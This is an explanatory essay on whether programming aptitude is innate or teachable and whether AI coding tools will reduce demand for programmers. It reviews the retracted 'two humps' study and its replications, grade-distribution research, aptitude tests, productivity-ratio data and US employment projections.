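# Programming skill and AI coding tools: is the ability to program innate, can it be taught widely, and will it still be in demand?

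## What are people disagreeing about?

Computer programming is writing instructions, known as code, that a computer can carry out. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, software developers held about 1.7 million jobs in the United States in 2025, at a median wage of $135,980 a year, against $50,980 for all occupations. Because the pay is so high, it matters who can enter the trade, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have also asked whether the trade will last. Arguments about this tend to conflate three claims.

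One disagreement is over the talent claim, which holds that programming needs an aptitude most people lack. This aptitude would have to be present before any instruction and predict how well a person will learn. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a contributor to the web framework Django, criticized the belief in a 2015 conference talk. Edge (2015) reported in *The programming talent myth* that Kaplan-Moss thought programmers sort one another into the brilliant and the useless, with no room in between. That would be a bimodal distribution, in which scores form two separate peaks. Kaplan-Moss once invited a student to a job interview after she had written thousands of lines of code to predict floods on the Kansas River, but she declined because she "was not really a programmer". Teachers have held the belief too. Ramalho (2019), in *Errata for a keynote*, regretted having quoted a paper on the "two humps"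 of programming ability to an audience of educators, and then learned that the paper had been retracted.

The teaching claim is that almost anyone can learn to program, given time and teaching. Kaplan-Moss defended it in a talk by comparing programming to running. More than half a million people had run a marathon the year before, most of them badly, and nobody supposes they all had a gift for it. The analogy proves little by itself, especially as Kaplan-Moss conceded in the same talk that nobody knows how to measure programming ability.

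The claim about demand is that AI is removing the need for programmers. *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes a difficult market for new graduates in fields such as software development, where AI is taking on more of the work. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) rejects the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. The two pieces conflict less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that individual careers may be rocky even if total demand stays healthy, so a fall in openings for beginners would not refute them.

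In their strong forms, the talent claim (most people lack the talent to program) and the teaching claim (almost anyone can learn) cannot both be true, but both can be false. If half of all adults could learn to program to a professional standard, for example, both would be false. Aptitude might also affect how fast people learn but not whether they reach that standard. Evidence against one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

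Neither of them settles the demand claim. Typing is about as teachable as an office skill can be, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of word processors and typists will fall by 34.4 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Very few people can play chess at grandmaster level, and computers have long played it better than any of them, so rarity is no protection against automation. (People still pay to watch grandmasters, so automation does not always end demand either.)

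People confuse these claims because they use one as a reason to care about another. Kaplan-Moss cited a forecast of 1.5 million unfilled US programming jobs by 2020 as a reason to let more people into the industry. If those jobs disappeared, that reason for recruiting would disappear too, but people's capacity to learn programming would not change.

### What the job consists of

If a clinic wants its booking system to send patients appointment reminders, somebody first has to find out whether it wants texts or emails, how long before the appointment to send them, and what should happen if the patient has already cancelled. Somebody then designs the change, deciding where the reminder program gets its data and what it does when the phone network is down. Next, somebody writes the code. An engineer tests it, and a colleague reviews it by reading it through before it goes live. Someone then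 maintains it for years, for instance by updating it when the text-message company changes its service.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the job similarly. It lists analysing users' needs, designing each piece of a system, testing, maintenance and documentation among developers' duties, and adds that writing code is "not their primary responsibility". The survey in *Time Warp* (2025), a study of developers' actual and ideal working weeks, also covers customer support tickets, security and mentoring new colleagues.

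Estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding depend heavily on what counts as coding, so a figure is of little use without its definition. In the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers reported spending 29 per cent of a regular week writing code, 17 per cent in meetings, 14 per cent debugging (finding and fixing faults) and 10 per cent running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey of 484 Microsoft developers that put coding at only 11 per cent, and another survey in which the share passes 60 per cent when coding includes debugging and tidying up existing code.

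This is why the difference between a task and an occupation matters. A task is one piece of work, such as fixing a fault, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers pay one person to do. The *Computer Programmers* entry in O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, includes writing and correcting programs, but also consulting managers about what a program is for, writing manuals and training users. Deciding how far a single task counts as programming also takes judgement. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) rates job tasks by how much of each involves programming, and treats "resolve customer-reported performance bottlenecks" as partly programming although the phrase doesn't mention code.

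Many statements about AI concern one task, but listeners take them to be about the whole occupation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the chief executive of Snap, the social media company, said in 2026 that AI generated 65 per cent of its new code. If Snap's engineers spent 29 per cent of their time writing code, like the developers in the field study, AI would affect about 19 per cent of their week (0.65 × 0.29), and less after subtracting the time spent checking its output. The estimate could be much larger if it included other tasks that developers use AI for. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* found that they used it most for writing code, tests and debugging, and writing code, debugging and running tests together took up more than half their week.

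Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, build it and deliver it. They argue that AI compresses only the middle layer, and that better models alone will not automate the other two. The second claim is a forecast, and much of the dispute over demand depends on whether it is right.

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced its own exposure categories in *Employment Projections* (2026). A highly exposed occupation may shrink, or it may grow because its workers get more done, so exposure is not a count of jobs lost.

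### "Computer programmers" and "software developers"

In ordinary speech, a programmer is anyone who writes software for a living, but US statistics separate computer programmers from software developers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes workers who turn the designs of developers and engineers into instructions that a computer can follow. In this classification, software developers work out what users need and design the software, and some also write the code. A job title is a poor guide to the category, since O*NET OnLine lists "Software Engineer" and "Developer" under software developers but "Java Developer" under computer programmers.

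The two categories differ greatly in size, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects one to grow and the other to shrink. Testers and web developers have their own categories.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 | 198,200 | +5.7% |
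| Web developers | 87,400 | 90,600 | +3.8% |

Figures for computer programmers alone can make programming look like a dying trade. *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported in its headline that employment was at its lowest level since 1980, but the article also explains that software developers are a separate group, with projected growth of 17 per cent over 2023–33. AI is also a poor explanation for most of the decline. In the household survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, the number of full-time computer programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 411,000 in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. It was 422,000 in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025.

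That last figure is about three times the 110,800 in the table, for the same occupation in the same year. A likely reason is that households describe their own jobs, while the projections are based mostly on employers' reports. Comparing one source's figure for one year with the other's figure for the next would be meaningless.

Quoting only the 10.2 per cent growth projected for developers gives too optimistic a picture. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already cut that projection from 16 per cent, the figure for 2024–34 in the August 2025 edition of its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Some of the growth may also be existing work being reclassified, since the Bureau expects the more skilled programming tasks to shift from programmers to developers. And the category includes people of every age, so it could grow while beginners found fewer openings.

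### Juniors and seniors, assistants and agents

Software engineers rank themselves by experience, though no official body sets the grades. Junior engineers are new to the work and usually take on small, well-specified tasks that a colleague checks. Mid-level engineers can take a whole feature from request to release with little supervision. Senior engineers make the larger design decisions, review other people's code and are responsible for the result. Some companies add further ranks. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of working developers, has answer options ranging from developer through senior developer to tech lead or staff engineer.

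Researchers rarely see any of this directly, so they use age, job title or the years of experience a job advert requires as a stand-in. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks employment through payroll records, treats workers aged 22 to 25 as early-career. This is reasonable for large groups but misclassifies many individuals. For example, it leaves out a 40-year-old junior engineer who has just finished a coding bootcamp, a short intensive course meant to lead straight to a programming job.

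AI coding tools also differ in how much of the work they do. A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes the program. The engineer at the clinic might type the first line of the reminder function, accept the assistant's next five lines and correct one of them. A coding agent takes on the whole task. The engineer describes the reminder feature, and the agent writes, runs and tests the code and fixes what fails. Agents can now often do this without help. We may therefore learn little about agents from a study of assistants.

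How people use a tool matters as well as what kind of tool it is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses data from the AI company Anthropic that separate automation, where users hand over a whole task, from augmentation, where they work through it with the AI. An engineer can use an agent either way.

### How researchers look for causes

Suppose the question is whether coding assistants lead firms to hire fewer junior engineers. All the figures in what follows are invented.

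The simplest evidence is a correlation, meaning that two things go together. Firms with an AI assistant hire six juniors a year on average, and firms without one hire seven. The assistant may be the reason, or firms that were short of money may have bought it to save on wages and would have hired fewer people anyway. The Stanford lab states that its public dashboard measures the correlation between AI exposure and employment, "rather than a causal link between the two".

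A randomised trial deals with the problem by choosing at random which firms get the assistant. Researchers could take 200 willing firms, give the assistant to 100 of them by lot and make the rest wait. Rich, poor, growing and shrinking firms will each be split roughly equally between the two groups, so if the groups later differ in hiring by more than luck would explain, the assistant is the likely cause. However, willing firms may not resemble the others, and a six-month trial cannot show what happens in five years.

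Often nobody can draw lots, because the firms have already chosen. Difference-in-differences then compares changes instead of levels. Say the adopting firms went from ten junior hires a year to six, while the other firms went from eight to seven. The adopters fell by four and the others by one, so the estimated effect of the assistant is

(6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3 hires a year.

The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the tool, hiring at the firms that adopted it would have changed as it did at the firms that didn't. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If the adopters were already planning to shrink, the tool did not cause the three missing hires. Researchers usually check whether hiring in the two groups moved together in the years before adoption. This helps, but it cannot rule out that a firm changed its plans in the same month it bought the software.

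In a natural experiment, an outside event assigns the treatment almost at random. For example, a legal delay might keep the assistant off the market for a year on one side of a border, with similar firms on both sides. Because the firms did not choose which side to be on, a gap in junior hiring that opened during that year would be fairly good evidence of the assistant's effect, as long as nothing else changed at the border at the same time.

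These methods suit some of the three claims better than others. Researchers cannot randomly assign aptitude, so the evidence on talent consists largely of correlations between what people could do before a course and how well they did in it. Teaching is easier to study because researchers can randomly assign places on a training programme. Demand is hard to study because AI companies release their models to everyone at about the same time, which leaves few unaffected firms to compare.

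## Are some people unable to learn to program?

The strongest version of the talent claim is that some people can learn to program and others cannot, however good the teaching. If that were true, a test taken before the first lesson might tell the two groups apart, and course marks should form two peaks. Researchers have looked for both such a test and such a pattern in marks.

### A test before the first lesson

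Saeed Dehnadi, a doctoral student at Middlesex University in London, and his supervisor Richard Bornat thought they had found such a test. Dehnadi and Bornat (2006), in *The camel has two humps*, described giving it to 61 students, about half of them at a further-education college and half in their first year at Middlesex, before any of them had had a programming lesson on their course. One question showed three lines of Java, a common programming language, and asked for the new values of a and b:

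```
int a = 10;
int b = 20;
a = b;
```

The first two lines create two variables, which are named places for storing numbers. In Java the third line copies the value of b into a, so both end up as 20. A beginner would not know this, since the equals sign means something else in algebra, but most of the students guessed anyway. They could have guessed, for example, that the line copies the value the other way (10 and 10), swaps the two values (20 and 10) or adds b to a (30 and 20). Dehnadi listed eleven such rules.

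Dehnadi and Bornat looked at whether a student kept to one rule, even if the rule was wrong. Suppose another question sets x to 5 and y to 3, followed by x = y. A student who answers "10 and 10" to the first question and "5 and 5" to this one is "consistent", because they copied from left to right both times, although both answers are wrong in Java. A student who answers "10 and 10" and then swaps x and y is "inconsistent", because they changed rules.

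Dehnadi and Bornat classed 27 students as consistent and 24 as inconsistent, and the other ten left all or almost all of the test blank. Of the 27 consistent students, 21 passed the end-of-course exam (78 per cent), against 8 of the other 34 (24 per cent). When they described the three groups to other programmers, most expected the students who had left the test blank to do best, because they had the sense not to answer questions they couldn't understand.

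Dehnadi and Bornat guessed that consistent students had already accepted that a computer follows meaningless rules blindly. They admitted that this was speculation, but they were much less careful about the test, claiming to predict success "with a very high degree of accuracy" and writing that teaching was "useless for those who are bound to fail". Their own figures contradict this, since almost a quarter of the students they expected to fail went on to pass.

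The design had problems too. Dehnadi taught or tutored the students himself. *On the Difficulty of Replicating Human Subjects Studies in Software Engineering* (Lung, Aranda and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that he also judged consistency subjectively, on a sheet that already showed how each student was doing in the course. Nobody recorded which students had programmed before. Those with some experience would probably answer consistently, because they knew the right rule, and would also have a head start in the course.

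### The replications and the retraction

In *Mental models, Consistency and Programming Aptitude*, Bornat, Dehnadi and Simon (2008) reported on a much larger trial of the test, with six experiments and more than 500 students at six institutions in three countries. They now had a fixed scoring rule, which counted students as consistent if they answered at least eight of the twelve questions in the same way, and they asked students about earlier programming. The table gives the results of the four experiments that could test the prediction. The last three rows include only students who said they had never programmed, and the first row uses a different exam from the one above.

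| Experiment | Consistent students who failed | Other students who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Barnet College and Middlesex, original study | 3 of 26 | 19 of 33 |
| Newcastle, Australia | 1 of 5 | 5 of 14 |
| Middlesex, repeat | 4 of 12 | 7 of 25 |
| Sheffield | 3 of 27 | 7 of 14 |

The strongest evidence against the test came from the repeat at Middlesex, one of the original sites. It used a better version of the test, and the consistent beginners failed slightly more often than the rest. The results at Sheffield, where the students were electrical engineers, were closer to those of the original study. Newcastle had too few beginners for a firm conclusion, but its results suggested that the test had been picking up prior programming experience. Of the 43 consistent students there, 33 already knew the correct Java rules when the course began, and nearly all of those had programmed before. Without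 them, the link between consistency and passing was no longer statistically significant.

Groups at York and Aarhus also found no effect, but almost all their students already knew how Java handles a line like a = b, which left hardly anyone to test the prediction on. Bornat and colleagues didn't count these results as evidence either way. They still concluded that the Middlesex repeat "demolishes the notion" that consistent students will mostly learn well and others mostly won't.

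Lung and colleagues ran a replication at the University of Toronto. Of the 96 students who took the test, 59 finished the course, and only 23 of those were beginners. Consistency made no detectable difference to whether a beginner finished in the top or bottom half. This is weak evidence, as the group was small, the volunteers got better marks than their classmates, and they had already started lectures when they took the test. Students who consistently used the correct rule did better than students who consistently used a wrong one. Lung and colleagues suggested that a firmly held wrong idea may be harder to correct than no idea, in which case consistency would help some beginners and hold others back.

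There may still be some relationship. *Harnessing Pre-Course Aptitude Tests to Predict Performance on an Introductory Programming Assessment*, by Kerr, Ball and Danino (May 2026), describes the replications as mixed. One later study supported the test for students with no experience, and so did a pooled analysis by Dehnadi and colleagues. Kerr and colleagues then gave 285 first-year students at the University of Lancashire a broader test, with questions about their background, their confidence and several programming concepts. A statistical model trained on the answers predicted the right category of result for 70 per cent of the students kept out of its training data. The model also uses prior experience, so this figure isn't a measure of aptitude. The researchers want to use the test to identify early who needs help, which seems more sensible than using an error-prone test to turn people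 away.

Bornat retracted the 2006 paper in 2014. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *The camel doesn’t have two humps*, he wrote that Dehnadi had not discovered an aptitude test and that the two of them "hadn't shown that nature trumps nurture". He had written the paper shortly after a bad reaction to an antidepressant, which had left him grandiose and combative. He also took back an earlier claim that the test was "100% accurate", which the data had contradicted at the time.

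Bornat withdrew some claims but still thought that Dehnadi had found "a phenomenon and a prediction", meaning that some beginners stick to one rule before anyone has taught them, and that this is related to how well they do. He also said that he no longer believed some people were incapable of learning to program. He had never had the evidence for that claim, but his dropping it doesn't show that everyone can learn.

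By then the paper had spread well beyond universities, although no journal had published it. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had cited it when telling readers that programming ability seems to divide people roughly into two groups. It dropped the claim in *The camel doesn't have two humps* (2014) and admitted that it should have been wary of a two-peaked distribution from the start, since most abilities follow a single-peaked curve. Five years after the retraction, Ramalho apologised for having quoted the paper.

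### Do grades have two peaks?

Even without the paper, many teachers believed in two groups because they thought they could see them in their own marks. Elizabeth Patitsas and colleagues checked whether grades show this pattern, in a study introduced by the commentary *Is There a Geek Gene?* (the "geek gene" is a nickname for inborn computing talent). They collected 30,214 final grades from all 778 undergraduate computer science classes at the University of British Columbia between 1996 and 2013.

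Patitsas and colleagues first calculated each class's kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that is low when marks pile up in two places far apart. This ruled out two peaks in 455 classes. They tested the other 323 with Hartigan's dip test, which measures whether the valley between two peaks is deeper than chance would produce in a single-peaked distribution. Only 45 classes, 5.8 per cent of all 778, had a valley that deep. Some are probably false alarms, because the test wrongly flags up to one single-peaked class in twenty. The researchers estimated that about 85 per cent of the classes followed a bell curve.

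The 5.8 per cent is not exact, because the test can easily miss a shallow dip between two peaks in a small class. All the grades also came from one university, and *Is There a Geek Gene?* points out that other institutions may handle withdrawals differently and that their grades may well have two peaks. But teachers had described the double hump as the normal pattern in programming courses, and it was rare at this university.

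A single peak doesn't rule out two groups of students, however. When two equally large groups each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the combined marks show two peaks only if the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If one group averages 55 marks and the other 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each, the averages are 15 marks apart, less than the 20 needed, so the combined marks have one peak. The British Columbia grades therefore don't count against a moderate difference between two kinds of student, but they do count against the large difference required by the claim that some people simply can't learn.

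Many teachers may see two peaks in computing grades partly because they expect to. Patitsas and colleagues showed six bar charts of grades to computing teachers, 53 of whom completed the study. Each chart showed 100 grades that a computer had generated from a single bell curve, and some charts were bumpy by chance. Before seeing them, 25 of the teachers, chosen at random, read that people commonly think computing grades have two peaks. Teachers were more likely to see two peaks in the charts if they had read this, or if they believed that some students are innately predisposed to do better.

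The first result is good evidence of a cause because the people who read the statement were chosen at random. The second is a correlation, so teachers may see humps that aren't there because they believe in talent, but they may also come to believe in talent because they keep seeing humps. The researchers found weak evidence for this second explanation as well.

The belief is common. In a 2007 survey cited in *Is There a Geek Gene?*, 77 per cent of computing faculty strongly disagreed that nearly everyone could succeed in the subject by working at it. Some may have disagreed because too many students arrive badly prepared, not because they thought talent was inborn. When Patitsas and colleagues piloted their own questions, some teachers said that by "predisposed" they meant experienced.

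### Two groups without two kinds of people

Grades in some classes probably do have two peaks, and talent is one possible explanation. In 2010 the computer scientist Anthony Robins proposed another, called learning edge momentum. Doucette explains it and tries to test it in *High Failure Rates in Introductory Computer Science Courses*.

It starts from the idea that people learn new things most easily at the edge of what they already know. In a history course this matters little, because a student who missed the lectures on Charlemagne can still follow the ones on Napoleon. Programming concepts depend on one another much more. A student who never understood conditionals (if the patient has cancelled, don't send the reminder) will struggle with loops, which repeat a step until some condition is met. Mastering one concept makes the next easier and missing one makes it harder, so a small difference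 in the first weeks can become a large one by the exam. That early difference may come down to luck, such as having flu in week two.

In a made-up example, a class of identical students takes a course with five concepts, and each student has a 50 per cent chance of mastering the first. If the concepts are unrelated, the chance is also 50 per cent for each later concept. If they are linked, the chance for each later concept is 90 per cent for students who mastered the previous one and 10 per cent for those who didn't.

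| Concepts mastered | Share of students, unrelated concepts | Share of students, linked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32.8% |

When the concepts are linked, about two thirds of the class end up with either everything or nothing, even though all the students are equally talented. Robins's own simulation also produced two peaks from identical students. This shows only that momentum could produce the pattern, not that it does.

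It is hard to tell whether students succeed because they are talented or because they grasp the first concepts in time, since the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. Both imply that students who do well early will do well later. Dehnadi's original students took his test again in week 3, after lessons on lines like a = b. Of the 28 who now used the correct rules, 26 passed a later exam, compared with 11 of the 31 who didn't. Using the correct rules in week 3 predicted exam results better than answering consistently before the course had. The successful students may have been more talented, or they may have got past the first concept in time.

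Doucette tested the two explanations on students who were retaking the course after failing it. Their grades should split into two peaks again if early success is mostly luck, but form a single low peak if these students lack some necessary talent. He compared two classes with many retakers and two with few. When he counted withdrawals as failures, all four classes had two peaks. When he excluded withdrawals, only one class did, and it had few retakers, which neither explanation predicts. He called the results inconclusive, but they do show that a second peak can depend on how a university records withdrawals.

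If Patitsas and colleagues are right, Robins's idea explains a pattern that hardly ever occurs. A milder version could still be true. Momentum might spread grades out, with weak starters falling further behind, without splitting the class into two groups.

Poor teaching could have the same effect. In an online discussion of the 2006 paper, one commenter asked why people treated the double hump as a fact about students and not about the way universities teach programming. A course may depend on a skill it never teaches, so students who picked it up elsewhere pass and the others get stuck. The commenter compared this to teaching children to read whole words without first teaching them the alphabet. Children who had learned their letters at home would do well, and the rest would seem to have no gift for reading.

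Another commenter replied that the hump turns up in many different courses, but this is a weak objection because the courses may all leave out the same thing. Dehnadi and Bornat made a stronger one: teachers had already tried new languages, tools and methods, and nothing had made a difference. However, they were mostly reporting an impression, not a controlled comparison. Their data do suggest that consistency is not what the courses leave out. Sixteen of the 34 students who were not consistent at first had become so by week 3, and their marks were barely better than those of the students who hadn't. With such small numbers, this is only a hint.

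Exams can also create two peaks. Many programming exams require students to write a whole program, which they either manage to do or don't. When Daniel Zingaro and colleagues split such a question into short parts that built on one another, the marks followed a bell curve.

### How many students fail, and what does failing show?

Dehnadi and Bornat opened their paper by stating that 30 to 60 per cent of every university computing department's intake fails the first programming course. Watson and Li reviewed the evidence for such figures in 2014. They found that most of it was anecdotal and that only one earlier study, a 2007 survey by Jens Bennedsen and Michael Caspersen, had tried to work out a worldwide rate. The survey put average failure at 33 per cent. Bennedsen and Caspersen didn't consider this alarmingly high, though other researchers have often cited them as if they had.

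Watson and Li found about the same rate by collecting pass rates from published papers. Bennedsen and Caspersen later relayed criticisms from the computing education researcher Mark Guzdial, who objected that nobody publishes a paper reporting ten years of bad results. He also noted that the review included some classes more than once and did not list the papers it drew on.

Newer estimates of the failure rate are lower. Bennedsen and Caspersen (2019), in *Failure rates in introductory programming*, repeated their survey with almost three times as many respondents and found a rate of 28 per cent. Simon, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues (2019), in *Pass Rates in Introductory Programming and in other STEM Disciplines*, found about 25 per cent. Kerr and colleagues still cited this range as the recent evidence in 2026. The drop may reflect a real improvement, but the surveys covered different institutions,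 so it could also come from who replied.

Simon and colleagues also compared pass rates in introductory programming courses with those in other introductory science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses. They found some evidence that programming's pass rates were towards the low end, but still within the range of the other subjects. A 25 per cent failure rate therefore does not prove that some people are innately unable to program, any more than similar rates in other subjects, such as chemistry, prove this about those subjects.

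Failure rates also depend on a university's grading standards. More than half the students in the original Dehnadi study failed, compared with 12.9 per cent of the Toronto class. The Toronto students may have been better prepared, but Lung and colleagues explain that their faculty also treats it as an anomaly if more than a fifth of a class scores below 60 per cent. A failure rate as high as the original study's would therefore have been very unlikely there, whatever the students knew.

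Failing a course shows that a student did not reach a particular standard in about twelve weeks, given their preparation and teaching. It is a reasonable sign that the student will struggle with the next course unless something changes, but it can't show how they would have done with twice the time or a different teacher. Failing the same course again adds less evidence than it might seem to if the teaching hasn't changed. Researchers could show that some people are unable to learn to program only by giving them plenty of time and several kinds of teaching and finding that they still made no progress, which none of these studies tried.

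Pass rates don't prove the teaching claim either. The 75 per cent who pass had chosen to take a programming course and had met a university's entry requirements, so the pass rate among all adults could be much lower. People may also learn at a range of speeds, which cognitive tests can measure, without falling into two groups. A first course mostly covers basics such as variables, conditionals and loops, so a student who has just passed one would still be far from able to build the clinic's reminder system.

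## How much of the difference between programmers is aptitude, and how much is practice?

Some learners pick up programming much faster than others, even if they don't divide into two groups, and some professionals finish in an afternoon what takes a colleague several days. Researchers have looked for evidence of aptitude by testing people before they learn to program, and for the effects of practice by comparing more and less experienced programmers.

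### Tests for choosing programmers

By the early 1960s IBM had a Programmer Aptitude Test. It consisted of pencil-and-paper reasoning puzzles, such as finding the next number in a series, and required no knowledge of programming. Tuseth, who reviewed early research on such tests in a thesis, reports that scores on it correlated closely with scores on another reasoning test, which used a piece of apparatus. The reasoning parts of IBM's tests were among the best predictors of how well people programmed. In a 1964 study, the reasoning section of a general test of mental abilities also carried the most weight in predicting results in training and on the job. The tests therefore seem to have measured general reasoning ability rather than a specific aptitude for programming.

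In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) gave a test of basic programming knowledge to nine trainees and twelve experienced programmers. The trainees' scores correlated with their class grades, but neither scores nor grades predicted how well they did on two programming tasks. Among the experienced programmers, the researchers found no link between test scores and performance. They suggested that a general skill matters most at the start and that more specialised skills gradually replace it, but acknowledged that this was a guess, given so few participants. The test also measured knowledge, which is not strictly the same as aptitude.

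Another explanation is that employers have already selected for much of what the test measures. Suppose scores correlate with job performance at 0.5 among all applicants, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If a firm hires only the quarter with the highest scores, the correlation among the people it hires falls to about 0.27, because their scores differ less. Duvall (1981), in *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, compared a similar test with supervisors' ratings of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company. With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.27 about two times in three. A weak result among working programmers is therefore poor evidence that aptitude doesn't matter.

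### What predicts learning Python?

Studying beginners avoids this problem, since no employer has selected them. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) studied 36 adults aged 18 to 35 who had never programmed. The researchers first tested the participants' reasoning with abstract puzzles, measured their working memory (how much they could hold in mind at once), numeracy and aptitude for learning foreign languages, and recorded the electrical activity of their brains at rest. The participants then took ten 45-minute sessions of an online course in Python, a popular programming language. The researchers measured how quickly they moved through the lessons, how well they could write a program that plays rock-paper-scissors, and how they scored on a 50-question knowledge test.

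The fastest learner went through the lessons about two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. For each outcome, Prat and colleagues built a statistical model by adding the measures one at a time and keeping those that improved the prediction. The table shows how much of the variation between learners each kind of measure accounted for. A dash means that kind of measure was not in the final model.

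| Measured before the course | Speed of learning | Writing a program | Knowledge test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and working memory | 12.8% | 57.9% | 30.9% | 34% |
| Language aptitude | 43.1% | 8.7% | – | 17% |
| Brain activity at rest | 10.0% | – | 20.3% | 10% |
| Numeracy | 6.1% | – | – | 2% |
| Unexplained | 28.0% | 33.3% | 48.8% | 37% |

The 2 per cent is only what numeracy contributed on top of the measures already in the model, so it doesn't show that mathematics hardly matters. On its own, numeracy correlated with the three outcomes at between 0.42 and 0.54, almost as strongly as language aptitude did (0.45 to 0.56). People who are good with numbers also tend to be good at reasoning, so numeracy adds little to a model that already includes reasoning.

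The exact shares are also unreliable. On its own, reasoning predicted speed of learning better than language aptitude did (0.66 against 0.56), but in the model for speed, language aptitude accounted for more than three times as much of the variation as reasoning. Some of the models had complete data for only 28 people, and choosing among many measures in such a small group tends to overstate how well the chosen ones predict. The links with brain activity were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number tested. The finding that reasoning predicts early progress in Python seems fairly solid, and it fits the older research on IBM's tests. But the ten sessions totaled only seven and a half hours, so the study can't show whether the slower learners would have caught up.

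### Why a predictor in adults is not necessarily innate

These abilities count as aptitude, but they need not be innate. A 25-year-old has had at least a decade of schooling, which teaches arithmetic and gives practice at taking tests. Someone who grew up speaking two languages, or had a good Latin teacher, may well do better on a test of language aptitude. Even a difference in brain activity could result from experience, because learning changes the brain.

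Programming might improve the abilities that seem to predict skill at it. *Programming experience associated with neural efficiency during figural reasoning* compared programmers with people who had never programmed. The programmers did better on the harder puzzles involving shapes, but not on verbal or numerical ones. Programming may have trained this kind of reasoning, or people who were already good at it may have become programmers. A comparison at a single point in time can't distinguish the two. Prat and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people before they learned to program, but they could not tell where the participants' abilities had come from.

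Twin studies are the usual way to look for genetic influence. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins were more alike in how fast they learned to program than fraternal twins were, that would suggest genes mattered, provided both kinds of twins had equally similar upbringings. None of the aptitude studies above used twins or genetic data, so they don't estimate how much of the difference is inherited. A twin study of programming wouldn't settle the teaching claim, because even if genes explained most of the differences between pupils who all had the same poor course, a better course might still help every one of them.

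### Are the best programmers ten times better?

Programmers often say that the best of them are ten times as productive as the others, and some take this as proof of talent. But "the others" could mean the worst programmers or the average ones, and the two comparisons give very different numbers.

The best-known source for the claim that programmers differ greatly is a study by Sackman and colleagues. In the 1960s many programmers had to hand in their programs and wait for the computer to run them, and the study tested whether giving them direct access would save time, which managers wanted to know. Twelve programmers, with seven years' experience on average, each wrote one program to evaluate algebraic equations and another to find the way through a maze. They debugged one with direct access and the other with a two-hour wait for each run. Direct access helped, but the differences between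 individuals were more striking.

| Task | Slowest | Fastest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging the algebra program | 170 hours | 6 hours | 28:1 |
| Debugging the maze program | 26 hours | 1 hour | 26:1 |
| Writing the algebra program | 111 hours | 7 hours | 16:1 |
| Writing the maze program | 50 hours | 2 hours | 25:1 |

The debugging ratios mix people who had direct access to the computer with people whose hours included time spent waiting. Some participants also wrote in a high-level language and others in machine code, which takes longer. A later analysis by Dickey, quoted by Mark Guzdial in *Communications of the ACM*, allowed for differences between the groups and attributed a range of only 5:1 to the programmers themselves. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* reanalysed the data, comparing only people who had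 done the same task in the same conditions, and found an average ratio of about 4:1.

Jørgensen's figure may make the differences look too small, however, because it comes from groups of four or five people. The gap between best and worst grows with the size of the group, even if people in general differ no more than before. To see by how much, suppose that the natural logarithm of programmers' speed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Somebody one standard deviation above the middle is then e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as fast as the median programmer. The fastest and slowest of 12 people are typically 3.26 standard deviations apart, which gives a ratio of

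e^(0.5 × 3.26) ≈ 5.1.

The same calculation for other comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Typical gap in standard deviations | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile and lower quartile | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| Fastest and slowest of 7 | 2.70 | 3.9 |
| Fastest and slowest of 12 | 3.26 | 5.1 |
| Fastest and slowest of 100 | 5.02 | 12 |
| Fastest and slowest of 494 | 6.07 | 21 |

So a 12:1 ratio and a 2:1 ratio can describe the same programmers. By the same reasoning, a 4:1 ratio in a group of four or five corresponds to roughly 8:1 in a group of twelve, which is still far below 28:1.

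A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. Jørgensen compiled four data sets in which developers had done identical tasks, and their average spread implies a value very close to 0.5. He also asked 74 software professionals to picture a team of seven doing the same job. On average, they thought the best would be 4.27 times as productive as the worst, not far from the 3.9 in the table. The ratio depends greatly on what is compared. Third Bit cites a data set collected by Lutz Prechelt in which the best-to-worst ratio was 105:1 overall but 17:1 among people using the same language. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) puts the ratio between the quartiles at only 2.55.

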